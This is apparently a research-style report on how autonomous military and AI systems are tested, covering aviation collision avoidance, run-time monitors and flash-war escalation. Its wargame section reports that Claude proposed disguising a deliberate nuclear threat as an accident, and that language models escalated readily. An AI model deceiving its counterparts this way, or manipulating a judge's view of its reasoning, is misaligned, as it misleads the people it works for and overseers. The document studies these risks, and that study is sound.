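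In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 simulated customer-service tasks. They compared an agent without shared notes with versions that could use notes about earlier failures. No notes existed yet on the first attempt at each task, so the version without notes and the version that received automatic warnings should have performed equally well.

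In the first set of runs, the version without notes completed 21 tasks that the other failed, and the other completed 11 that it failed. This was a gap of 10 percentage points, although the two set-ups were equivalent. When the researchers repeated the experiment, each version completed 13 tasks that the other failed, so the gap disappeared. Another comparison showed a statistically significant gap of 18 points the first time and 3 points in the opposite direction the second.

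Much of this variation could come from the interaction. Another copy of the model played the customer, and a slight difference in its opening message could change the rest of the conversation.

Over both sets of runs, the estimated gap between the two equivalent versions was 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten published results from eight papers and found that seven were smaller than 12 points. But those papers used other models, tasks and measures, and nobody had measured how much their systems varied between runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the list "not a verdict on the underlying systems". The variation also depended on the task. In a smaller trial where Haiku handled airline bookings instead of retail orders, the gaps were about zero.

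The seven improvements may therefore be real, but the study shows that a single set of runs can produce a convincing difference where none exists.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also calculate how many tasks a reliable comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 55%, testers would need 1,565 tasks for each version, or 1,003 if both versions attempt the same tasks. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% would take 93 tasks for each version, or 61 if both attempt the same ones. The retail benchmark has only 114 tasks. A live exercise in which two air-defence units handle 40 simulated attacks under each of two arrangements would be too small to detect even a 20-point difference reliably.

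### Which claims tests can still support

A failed component test is usually more informative than a passed one. A radar that misreads aircraft by itself will probably misread them in a network too, but one that works well alone may still cause problems there. Wood argues that the purpose of testing is to find failures, and that public outrage at every failure would encourage developers to hide them.

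Richard and colleagues divide the case for deploying a system into claims about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. They think the argument is the weak point for AI agents. An agent might pass every required test, and its developer might still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature. "This planning system is safe" would be a broad claim. A narrower one might be that the system only advises on fuel supplies, that software blocks it from issuing orders, and that its estimates for the same situation vary by no more than 10% between runs. Testers could check each part of that claim, including the steps the system took to reach its estimates, but the results would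 not show what happens if someone connects the system to a weapon.

Richard and colleagues set out ten narrower claims of this kind. None covers whether a human can supervise the system effectively, because the researchers did not review the human-factors methods needed to assess that. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of tests and agents, without running any tests themselves, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Many of the methods they hope will support the narrower claims exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

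## Which methods of testing and design reduce the uncertainty?

On 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo plane and a Russian-built charter plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The crew instructed to climb descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people, according to Fortune (2015).

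TCAS relies on a fixed assumption that pilots start to respond after five seconds and then accelerate the aircraft up or down at 0.25 g. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that this makes the system less robust, because real pilots' responses vary. At Überlingen, switching the second crew's instruction from "descend" to "climb" would have prevented the collision, but the system's rules did not allow it. Engineers later corrected the rules for that situation and began work on a successor, ACAS X, that treats pilots' responses as random. ACAS X is a good test case because researchers have published both its simulated results and records of how pilots respond to instructions to climb or descend.

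### Advice for pilots who may not follow it

TCAS runs on a large collection of hand-written rules. ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US aviation regulator, looks up its advice in a precomputed table that covers as many as ten million situations two aircraft could be in.

Engineers first set a large cost for a near-collision and small costs for alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction. The computer then starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each earlier situation, it calculates the expected cost of every possible instruction, including none:

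cost of the instruction + sum of (probability of each next situation × expected cost of that situation).

It enters the cheapest instruction in the table. The probabilities allow for a wide range of delays before the pilot responds.

The assumed response delays can change whether the table specifies an alert. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points, an alert carries a penalty of 10, and there is a 10% chance of a near-collision in four seconds. Staying silent has an expected penalty of 1,000. If every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, an alert comes too late and raises the expected penalty to 1,010, so the table specifies no alert. But if one pilot in five would respond fast enough to avoid the other aircraft, an alert's expected penalty is 10 + 0.8 × 1,000, or 810, so the table specifies one.

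Engineers set the penalties in ACAS X by judgement, and their first choices had side effects. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning. In the first three, ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive ones that require a climb or descent. Engineers then raised the penalty for instructions that differ greatly from what the aircraft is already doing.

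### What the simulations found

Near-collisions are too rare to study on ordinary flights, so researchers simulate them. A program moves two simulated aircraft along realistic paths, adds sensor errors, works out whether the collision avoidance system would issue a command, and records the outcome (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The ACAS X team ran millions of these encounters. They also replayed more than 100,000 recorded ones, simulated particular procedures with pilot and controller mistakes deliberately included, and tried flight paths more extreme than any on record.

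Holland and colleagues found that for every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without either system, 36 happened with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X, a fall of 59%. ACAS X also cut the number of alerts by at least half. TCAS caused about 16 of the 36 near-collisions by giving instructions that brought together aircraft that would otherwise have stayed safely apart. ACAS X caused about 8 of the 15 in the same way.

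### What pilots do with the advice

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a report for the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar records from nine million flight hours to examine 1,176 TCAS instructions to pilots. Pilots followed between 38% and 55% of them correctly, depending on how and when the researchers measured the response. For instructions to climb or descend, the figure never exceeded 33%. By one method, about 40% of pilots responded to these instructions in the right direction but too weakly, and about 5% went the opposite way.

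The measurements are uncertain. An earlier article, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported opposite responses to 34% of all instructions, but according to the later report, the method may have over-counted them. Rates also vary between studies. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) reports compliance of 41% for climbs and 59% for descents in US radar data.

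Ignoring a collision-avoidance instruction is often harmless. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that 51% of US alerts concerned aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically, as their pilots intended. US pilots may also disregard an instruction if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can avoid it.

The simulated 59% improvement of ACAS X over TCAS comes from tests with a standard model of pilot response, and the international standard model makes the same assumptions as TCAS. Suppose only one of the two aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, and its pilot ignores 40% of instructions and has no protection in those cases. Out of 1,000 near-collisions, about 422 would still happen with TCAS and about 409 with ACAS X, so the improvement would shrink from 59% to 3%. This calculation overstates the effect of ignored instructions, because a weak response still helps and pilots often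 ignore instructions when they can see there is no danger. Still, once the advice is good, most of the remaining risk depends on whether people follow it.

### Where a simulation gets its people

Such tests are limited because a simulation contains only the behaviour its developers thought of. The designers of ACAS X, for example, had not modelled landings on closely spaced parallel runways, and an early version gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS in those landings, an increase of more than a third. The team discovered this by testing the system on encounters from outside the model they had used to design it.

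Londner and Moss tested the assumptions about pilots in a similar way. They used 80,955 recorded encounters to find which features, such as the type of airspace or the aircraft's vertical speed, best predicted whether the pilot would comply. Earlier models had applied the same response rules to every encounter. When they used their own model to simulate dangerous encounters, Londner and Moss found that the standard models may underestimate the risk of collision.

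A simulation that uses pilots' average compliance with instructions can be misleading even when the average is accurate. Suppose pilots follow 90% of instructions in easy encounters and 10% in hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Average compliance is then 50%. If only the hard encounters can end in a collision, the simulation will assume five times the actual compliance in those encounters.

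Records can correct these errors in civil aviation because pilots are not trying to defeat the system, whereas an enemy is trying to and may change tactics as soon as one stops working. Testers can run a simulation against many different opponents and report how much the results vary, but they can't know how likely each opponent is. Porter and colleagues suggest also measuring how quickly an enemy can find a weakness and how quickly developers can fix it. If finding one takes two weeks and fixing it takes thirteen, the enemy will have a weakness to exploit about 87% of the time.

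### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing chooses a small set of tests that together include every pair, or every triple, of settings. The F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 shows what covering pairs can miss. Suppose testers reduce the situation to three settings with two values each. Four tests then cover every pair:

| Firing mode | Radar picture | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
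| Semi-automatic | Clear | Standby |
| Semi-automatic | False missile | Ready |
| Automatic | Clear | Ready |
| Automatic | False missile | Standby |

None of the four tests would lead to a missile launch without an operator's approval. The battery fired when the radar showed a false missile, the computer was in automatic mode and the launchers were ready, a combination that is not in the table. Tests that cover every combination of three components' modes would include it. For the earlier example of ten components with five modes each, this takes at least 125 tests, compared with nearly ten million to test every combination of all ten.

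If every triple passes, testers know that no combination of up to three listed settings reliably causes a failure. They learn little about failures that depend on timing or chance, and nothing about a setting that nobody listed, such as a false missile. The saving also depends on failures needing only a few settings to coincide. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents, and that it is least tested for how agents are connected.

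### Looking for rare failures

Testers can also run fewer tests by making rare events common in a simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a near-collision can happen only if a controller contradicts the collision-avoidance system and a pilot ignores the system, and each happens once in 1,000 encounters. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. Testers can simulate each at a rate of one in ten, so that both occur in about 100 of 10,000 runs. They then count each of those runs as one ten-thousandth of a normal run, because both events are 100 times too common. If 30 of those runs end in a near-collision, the estimated rate is 0.3 in a million encounters.

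The correction is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. At Überlingen, the pilot ignored the system because the controller had contradicted it. If half of all pilots follow the controller in that situation, the two events coincide once in 2,000 encounters, and an estimate of once in a million is 500 times too low. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

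Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of sampling them. A learning program controls the chance events in an aircraft simulation, such as gusts, sensor errors and pilots' delays. It scores points for bringing the aircraft closer together and loses points for using unlikely events. Over many runs, it finds increasingly plausible ways to cause a near-collision. For example, it would lose fewer points for three independent delays that each have a one-in-ten chance, or one in 1,000 together, than for a single extreme delay with a one-in-10,000 chance.

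The search finds specific failures for engineers to fix, but it doesn't measure the overall failure rate. It may also keep finding one kind of failure and miss others, so finding no failures doesn't prove that a system is safe.

### Real crews with simulated systems

Exercises can use real people where a simulation has to rely on assumptions about how people behave. A crew might sit at its normal consoles while a computer adds aircraft, false tracks or a faulty identification system to the display. Porter and colleagues recommend testing humans and autonomous systems together in both simulated and live settings. They also want one organisation to be responsible for finding emergent behaviour, and a regular joint exercise to provide results for checking the simulations.

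Tests with pilots can reveal effects that would be hard to calculate. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots fully complied in 68% of runs and that training helped. Automatic advisories raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus now offers a function that uses the autopilot to help crews follow TCAS. A manufacturer testing such a function could miss a problem in a particular manoeuvre if it looked only at average compliance.

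Exercises are expensive, and the crews know that nobody will shoot at them. Exercises are more useful for showing that a misunderstanding can happen than for measuring how often it will.

### Monitors that take over

A run-time monitor checks a complicated controller while it operates and hands over to a simpler one if the system approaches a limit. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the handover takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act at least 60 metres from the boundary. Engineers can test this rule and the simpler braking controller thoroughly even if they can't fully test the complicated one.

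The monitor still needs correct information. If it uses the same satellite signal as the controller, a false signal will give both the wrong position. The system also needs a safe action to switch to. A drone can stop and hover, but an air-defence battery that stops firing may let a missile through.

Monitors can interact with one another too. Two drones whose monitors both respond to danger by climbing could climb into each other. TCAS resolves such conflicts with a tie-breaking rule. If the two units select incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number must reverse.

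For AI agents, the equivalent is software that checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule. It might reject an order to move a unit unless an officer has authorised it.

### Limits and pauses

Limiting the area and duration of an autonomous weapon's search reduces the number of chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose objects that the weapon would mistake for targets appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for five hours would encounter ten of them on average, compared with 0.1 for one that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour.

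A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage however often the weapon makes mistakes. Commanders need to apply it to the whole force, since twenty weapons limited to two attacks each can still make forty wrong ones. A clock, a position sensor and a counter can enforce limits on duration, area and engagements without using the target classifier. A limit on target type is weaker because it depends on that classifier. If the classifier mistakes buses for military lorries, a rule that permits attacks only on military lorries will not protect the buses.

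Deliberate pauses loosen tight coupling, as the five-second halt in the futures market did. If two forces' machines respond to each other once a second, they can exchange 600 responses in ten minutes. A one-minute wait before each response reduces that to ten and gives commanders time to talk. But the wait does not lower the loop gain, so an exchange that grows with each response will still grow unless someone intervenes.

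Pauses help most when new information is about to arrive. ACAS X sometimes delays an alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because a few seconds later it may be clearer which will end up higher. This avoids some unnecessary alerts and some instructions that it would later have to reverse. But delaying a corrective action can do harm, as happens when an aircraft takes longer to respond to the pilot's stick. Designers should therefore build in a pause before an attack, while making sure that any information that could stop it arrives without delay.

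### Fielding in stages

Porter and colleagues propose treating hard-to-certify systems like newly qualified doctors. The military first approves the least risky function, under supervision. While the system does that job, it records what it would have done with more dangerous functions. If those choices prove sound, the military approves more functions and gradually reduces supervision.

Recording what a system would have done is safe, but it can't reveal a feedback loop, because people and other machines can't react to an action the system never takes. If bordeebook's pricing program had only recorded the price it would have charged for the fly book, profnath's price would not have risen in response, and the log would have shown nothing unusual. Each new function therefore needs a small live trial with the other systems it will affect.

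Tests also need repeating as the system changes. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved version, occasionally running it on a sample of the live system's inputs, and comparing the results. They also suggest setting conditions under which earlier evidence expires, and repeating whole-system checks whenever a new agent joins. They consider it unresolved how much change should trigger a new test.

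### Claims that evidence could support

These are the ten narrower claims about AI agents that Richard and colleagues think more mature methods could support:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in a stated role and setting | Tests that sample conditions from that setting | War is harder to specify in advance than roads and weather |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its final answer looks right | Step-by-step review, sometimes with an AI model as judge | Altering only the agent's written reasoning can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90% |
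| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | Attempts to make the agent break the rules | Rules are more specific than a commander's aims |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory, then monitoring in use | Good overall results can hide instability in places |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays that alter one stored memory at a time | A replay reproduces the recorded set-up, not the whole system in service |
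| Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information in time | Tracing of copies and summaries | Damage may build up before every copy changes |
| Confidence in single agents carries over to the group, or testers can measure and explain the difference | Tests that vary how agents connect | Covering only a few settings at a time rests on an unvalidated premise |
| Testers can observe and describe what agents pass to one another | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard ways to record who delegated what are still emerging |
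| Testers can trace a failure to its source and describe how errors spread | Planted faults | Automatic checks can miss information in the right format that is wrong |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

The claim about checking actions is probably the easiest to establish, because testers can write down a forbidden action and see whether the software blocks it. The claim about new abilities or goals is much harder, since testers must look for something they can't describe in advance.

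### Lower probability or smaller consequences

Testing reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't by itself reduce the probability of a bad interaction or the damage one does. The probability falls only if someone fixes the faults that tests find or decides not to use the system. Monitors reduce the probability directly, as do limits on area and duration, which give the weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. Caps on engagements and pauses after the first error reduce only the consequences. Staged fielding mainly keeps the consequences small while people are still discovering faults.

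Suppose twenty weapons share a fault that, if it appears, makes every attack wrong, and each weapon can make six attacks. Testers know only that the fault will appear in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 deployments. The expected number of wrong attacks per deployment is then between 0.012 and 1.2. A monitor that catches the fault 90% of the time cuts both figures to a tenth, but if the fault also deprives the monitor of correct information, the monitor may not reduce them at all. Limiting each weapon to one attack cuts both figures to a sixth, regardless of the fault's cause or frequency.

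The cap also prevents five-sixths of the correct attacks, which commanders may not accept. If even one wrong attack would be intolerable, the cap is not enough, because the first attack may be the wrong one. Commanders would then need strong evidence that the probability of a wrong attack is very low, which is the hardest thing to establish by testing.

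## Could opposing autonomous forces escalate a crisis that nobody ordered?

A "flash war" is a hypothetical clash in which two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other and start or widen a conflict before either government has decided to fight. The name echoes the stock-market flash crash of 2010. No documented war has begun this way, so concern about it rests on an argument, a few wargames and comparisons with civilian accidents.

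### The argument and its premises

Suppose two rival countries keep armed drones on opposite sides of a disputed strait. Each side's software reacts to the other side's drones, and neither side can test the two forces together. The reactions come faster than people can review them, and no outside authority can halt an exchange. If all four conditions hold, nobody can predict how an exchange would end or step in once it has started.

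Scharre compared the danger with that of high-speed trading and explained why militaries might accept it anyway. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes him as saying that victory in a fight between swarms may depend more on better algorithms and faster reactions than on better aircraft. Each side then has a reason to remove the delay that a human decision adds. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only when events moved too fast for humans to react, but he conceded that a less cautious rival might force it to reconsider.

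The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, emphasised that armies keep their combat software secret from each other. When two such systems meet, neither designer knows what rules the other system follows.

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, connected the argument to the Cold War idea of crisis stability. A weapon makes a crisis less stable if it gives people a reason to attack before they have checked what is happening. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two swarms are deployed close together during a severe crisis. A swarm that responds too slowly may be destroyed, so its software must react to signs of attack within a split second. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could trigger that response.

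The premise about testing is the most secure, because of Sharkey's point about secrecy. The premise about mutual reaction needs a further condition. An exchange grows only if the loop gain, which is the product of the two forces' average responses to each attack, is above one. If one force answers each attack with 0.8 attacks on average and the other with 1.5, the gain over a full round is 1.2, and the exchange grows about sixfold in ten rounds. The more restrained force can't see the other's figure. If its opponent might answer each attack with three, it can be sure of damping the exchange only by launching fewer than one attack for every three it receives.

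Altmann and Sauer call the interaction of autonomous swarms unpredictable, so an exchange might escalate or fizzle out. They also describe a fear that makes escalation more likely: commanders who are afraid of losing their swarm have a reason to program a very large response to a small sign of danger.

The civilian examples are weaker evidence that autonomous systems could escalate a crisis too fast for people to intervene. Booksellers' pricing algorithms raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million, but that took weeks. The 2010 stock market flash crash is a closer match, although exchanges can pause trading and no equivalent authority can pause a war.

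One side can sometimes end an exchange on its own by limiting how many missiles it fires. Suppose each force has 50 missiles, answers every missile with two, and takes two seconds to respond. After one accidental launch, both forces would fire everything they had within 14 seconds. But if the force that fired by accident had a limit of ten missiles, the other would fire 20 and stop, for a total of 30 instead of 100. This works only if the other side's machines only fire in response, and the commander who sets the limit must accept being hit by twice as many missiles as he fires.

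### Accidents, exchanges and misunderstandings

"Flash war" covers three different dangers, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

An accidental first shot can happen without any interaction between the opposing forces. It is a reliability problem, and the risk grows with the length of the crisis and the number of weapons on alert. If each of two forces has a 1% chance per day of firing by mistake, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accidental shot in a 30-day crisis is about 45%.

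Once an exchange has begun, its growth depends on interaction. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) give two examples of how this could happen: volatile encounters between autonomous vehicles in the air or under water, and automated responses to cyberattacks. They argue that automated self-defence could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine, but they do not report a case of this.

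People can also misread what a machine has done. A government whose patrol boat has been sunk cannot tell from the wreck whether the cause was a software fault, a local commander's settings or an order from the rival's capital. It may retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. The escalation can take place over days of meetings, with people deciding every step after the sinking.

### What wargames and simulations have found

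For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues at the US research institute RAND ran a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. This makes it harder to separate a machine's act from a government's. If a leader publicly switches a fleet to automatic fire as a warning and a ship then fires by mistake, the other side can reasonably hold the leader responsible. Such a threat may also have advantages. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them.

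RAND's researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between governments, especially signals that a side wants to calm things down. Their exploratory game shows that players who know they are in a game can escalate by accident with fast machines, but one game can't show how often that would happen or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower machines.

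Later studies replaced the human players with language models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run imaginary countries and found, in Payne's summary, that several tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Those models are now several generations old, and the study matters mainly because it prompted better studies. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario greatly affected what they did.

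Payne's own study is the most detailed. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously. Each announced an intention, then privately selected one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

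Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew the change was unintended. This happened in 86% of the games, and players sometimes tried to exploit it. In one game, Claude proposed in its written reasoning to use its own accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent might see both as parts of one strategy.

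At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model took any nuclear step, from an alert upwards, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini selected it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule. On Payne's scale, where all-out war is 1,000, GPT-5.2 had selected 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and the simulation raised both to the maximum. In both games, GPT-5.2 had already escalated most of the way by choice, and the accident took it the rest of the way. This is a good reason to worry more about malfunctions late in a crisis than early in one.

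Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. But Payne points out that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the time limit may not be the whole explanation.

### What the simulations cannot show

Payne's games provide little evidence about a flash war in the strict sense, because the models chose their moves simultaneously and neither side could gain by reacting faster. The models acted as heads of government, with no drone software involved and no supervisor trying to keep up. The games are mostly relevant to the third danger, misreading, but even there the rules made it impossible for opponents to recognise an accident. They show how three models used that ambiguity, but they don't measure how often real governments would be fooled.

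The set-up probably also encouraged aggression. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with invented states and conditions for victory. Players in some scenarios were told that their opportunity might not come again. A model that treats the task as a game to be won has no reason to fear the outcome as a president would, and Payne suggests that an absence of fear may help explain how readily the models used nuclear weapons.

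War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists further weaknesses of language models as players. Their answers depend on the wording of the prompt, they struggle to remember long games, and the reasoning they print may not be what produced the decision. The article adds that human players are an imperfect standard too, since each brings a personal history that no experiment can control. Running more games with different people averages out some of that variation, but running the same model a thousand times mostly repeats one player's habits. Even if all those games agreed, they would be weak evidence about how any other player would act.

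None of these studies can provide the probability of an accidental war. Estimating it would require knowing how often opposing forces will meet, under what rules and with what software, and governments keep most of this secret.

### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Missile flight time slows an exchange only if each side waits for missiles to arrive before responding. A share order takes effect within a fraction of a second, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. That is enough time for an alert operator to intervene, though not for a president. If software responds to a launch, or to a radar beam that usually comes before a launch, the exchange can run at the speed of those signals, however slow the missiles are. Automated responses to a cyberattack may involve no flight time.

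Limited ammunition also restricts how far the machines can escalate by themselves. In the example above, the shooting stopped after 14 seconds because neither side had any missiles left. Unlike market contracts, which can be traded repeatedly, a missile can be used only once. But 100 missiles could sink several ships, and two governments that had each just been attacked would then have to decide what to do next.

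That decision is probably the strongest protection. States have often suffered deadly incidents without going to war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake, and the United States accepted an apology. Leaders who want to avoid a war can usually treat an incident as an accident, and a software malfunction would be a convenient explanation.

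Altmann and Sauer's best reply concerns nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, people had time to check false warnings because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Swarms might be able to attack missile submarines, radar antennas or command posts. Even if such an attack had little chance of disarming a country, its leaders might feel less able to wait during a crisis. They would still have time to make political decisions between an incident and a war, but they would have less of it and be more afraid.

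Automation may also make a crisis less likely to escalate by keeping people out of danger. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have been under much more pressure to go ahead.

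Altmann and Sauer, however, argue that governments are more willing to use force when none of their own soldiers are at risk, and say that wargames have supported this. Cheap swarms that are hard to defend against would add a reason to strike first. RAND's game also supports their argument, since it suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

Drones could make encounters more frequent but each one less likely to lead to serious fighting, so the overall risk depends on the size of each effect. For example, if crewed aircraft have ten encounters a year, each with a 2% chance of leading to serious fighting, the expected number of cases is 0.2 a year. If drones triple the number of encounters and cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected number falls to 0.15. If they cut the chance only to 1%, it rises to 0.3. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case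 is closer to the truth.

Altmann and Sauer note that the escalation they describe could happen only if both sides have autonomous weapons.

### Agreements between rivals

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies had been harassing each other at sea, agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters. Ships were to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

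Such an agreement could set minimum distances. A drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses one kilometre in 20 seconds but takes almost seven minutes to cross 20 kilometres. The agreement could also define signals that show whether a person is in control of a vessel and how close others may come. These rules would make accidental shots less likely to hit anything and would slow down an exchange of fire, and unlike a hotline, they work without anyone reacting in time.

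Altmann and Sauer consider a stricter version, in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between swarms and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state able to build swarms would give up so much military capability. Their doubt seems right for a general limit on swarms, but states might more easily accept a rule against approaching missile submarines, because it would give their own submarines some protection.

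Compliance would be hard to check, since the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a single software setting. Altmann and Sauer suggest that weapons carry a "glass box", a secure recorder of the data passing between machine and operator, which an international body could examine after a suspicious attack. They designed it to enforce a treaty, but it could also help a government that is telling the truth about an accident. Because a government that attacked on purpose also has reason to claim a malfunction, a sealed record made before the crisis would be stronger evidence than a denial alone, if the government were willing to hand it over.

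Hotlines help governments avoid misreading each other. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and China have taken longer to agree on anything comparable for AI. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

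That November in Peru, the two countries did reach an accord, which the newspaper describes as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House's statement at the time was narrower, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, AI could still help produce the warning that a person uses to make the decision.

In May 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, revived the idea of an emergency channel between the US and China. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to create one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' closely matching announcements, though the White House refers to "SI" (super intelligence) and China's State Council to AI. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents.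 The White House gave no starting date, and according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

Experts who spoke to the broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had cyber incidents in mind. Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He notes that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. None of this clearly covers two navies' drones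 shooting at each other, an incident that might go through military channels instead.

On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He expected the dialogue to advance at the meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

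Even a well-run channel would be too slow to stop a 14-second exchange. It would help in the following hours, when each government has to decide what the other meant, but only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Officials would have more reason to answer if they had already used a channel for minor incidents and found the other side's explanations accurate.

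## What do the rules on weapons require about unpredictable behaviour?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war limits their use. The main rules protecting civilians are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

### What a commander must foresee

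An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Because the protocol refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, an attacker cannot weigh the two without some means of estimating the harm.

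Suppose a commander wants to launch a loitering weapon that searches a wide area for radar signals. The law requires her to know what kinds of radar would trigger it, whether people live near them, and whether that could change while the weapon circles. It doesn't require her to know which radar the weapon will hit, because she can't. If a nearby civilian airport uses a similar radar, she must keep the weapon away from it or not launch.

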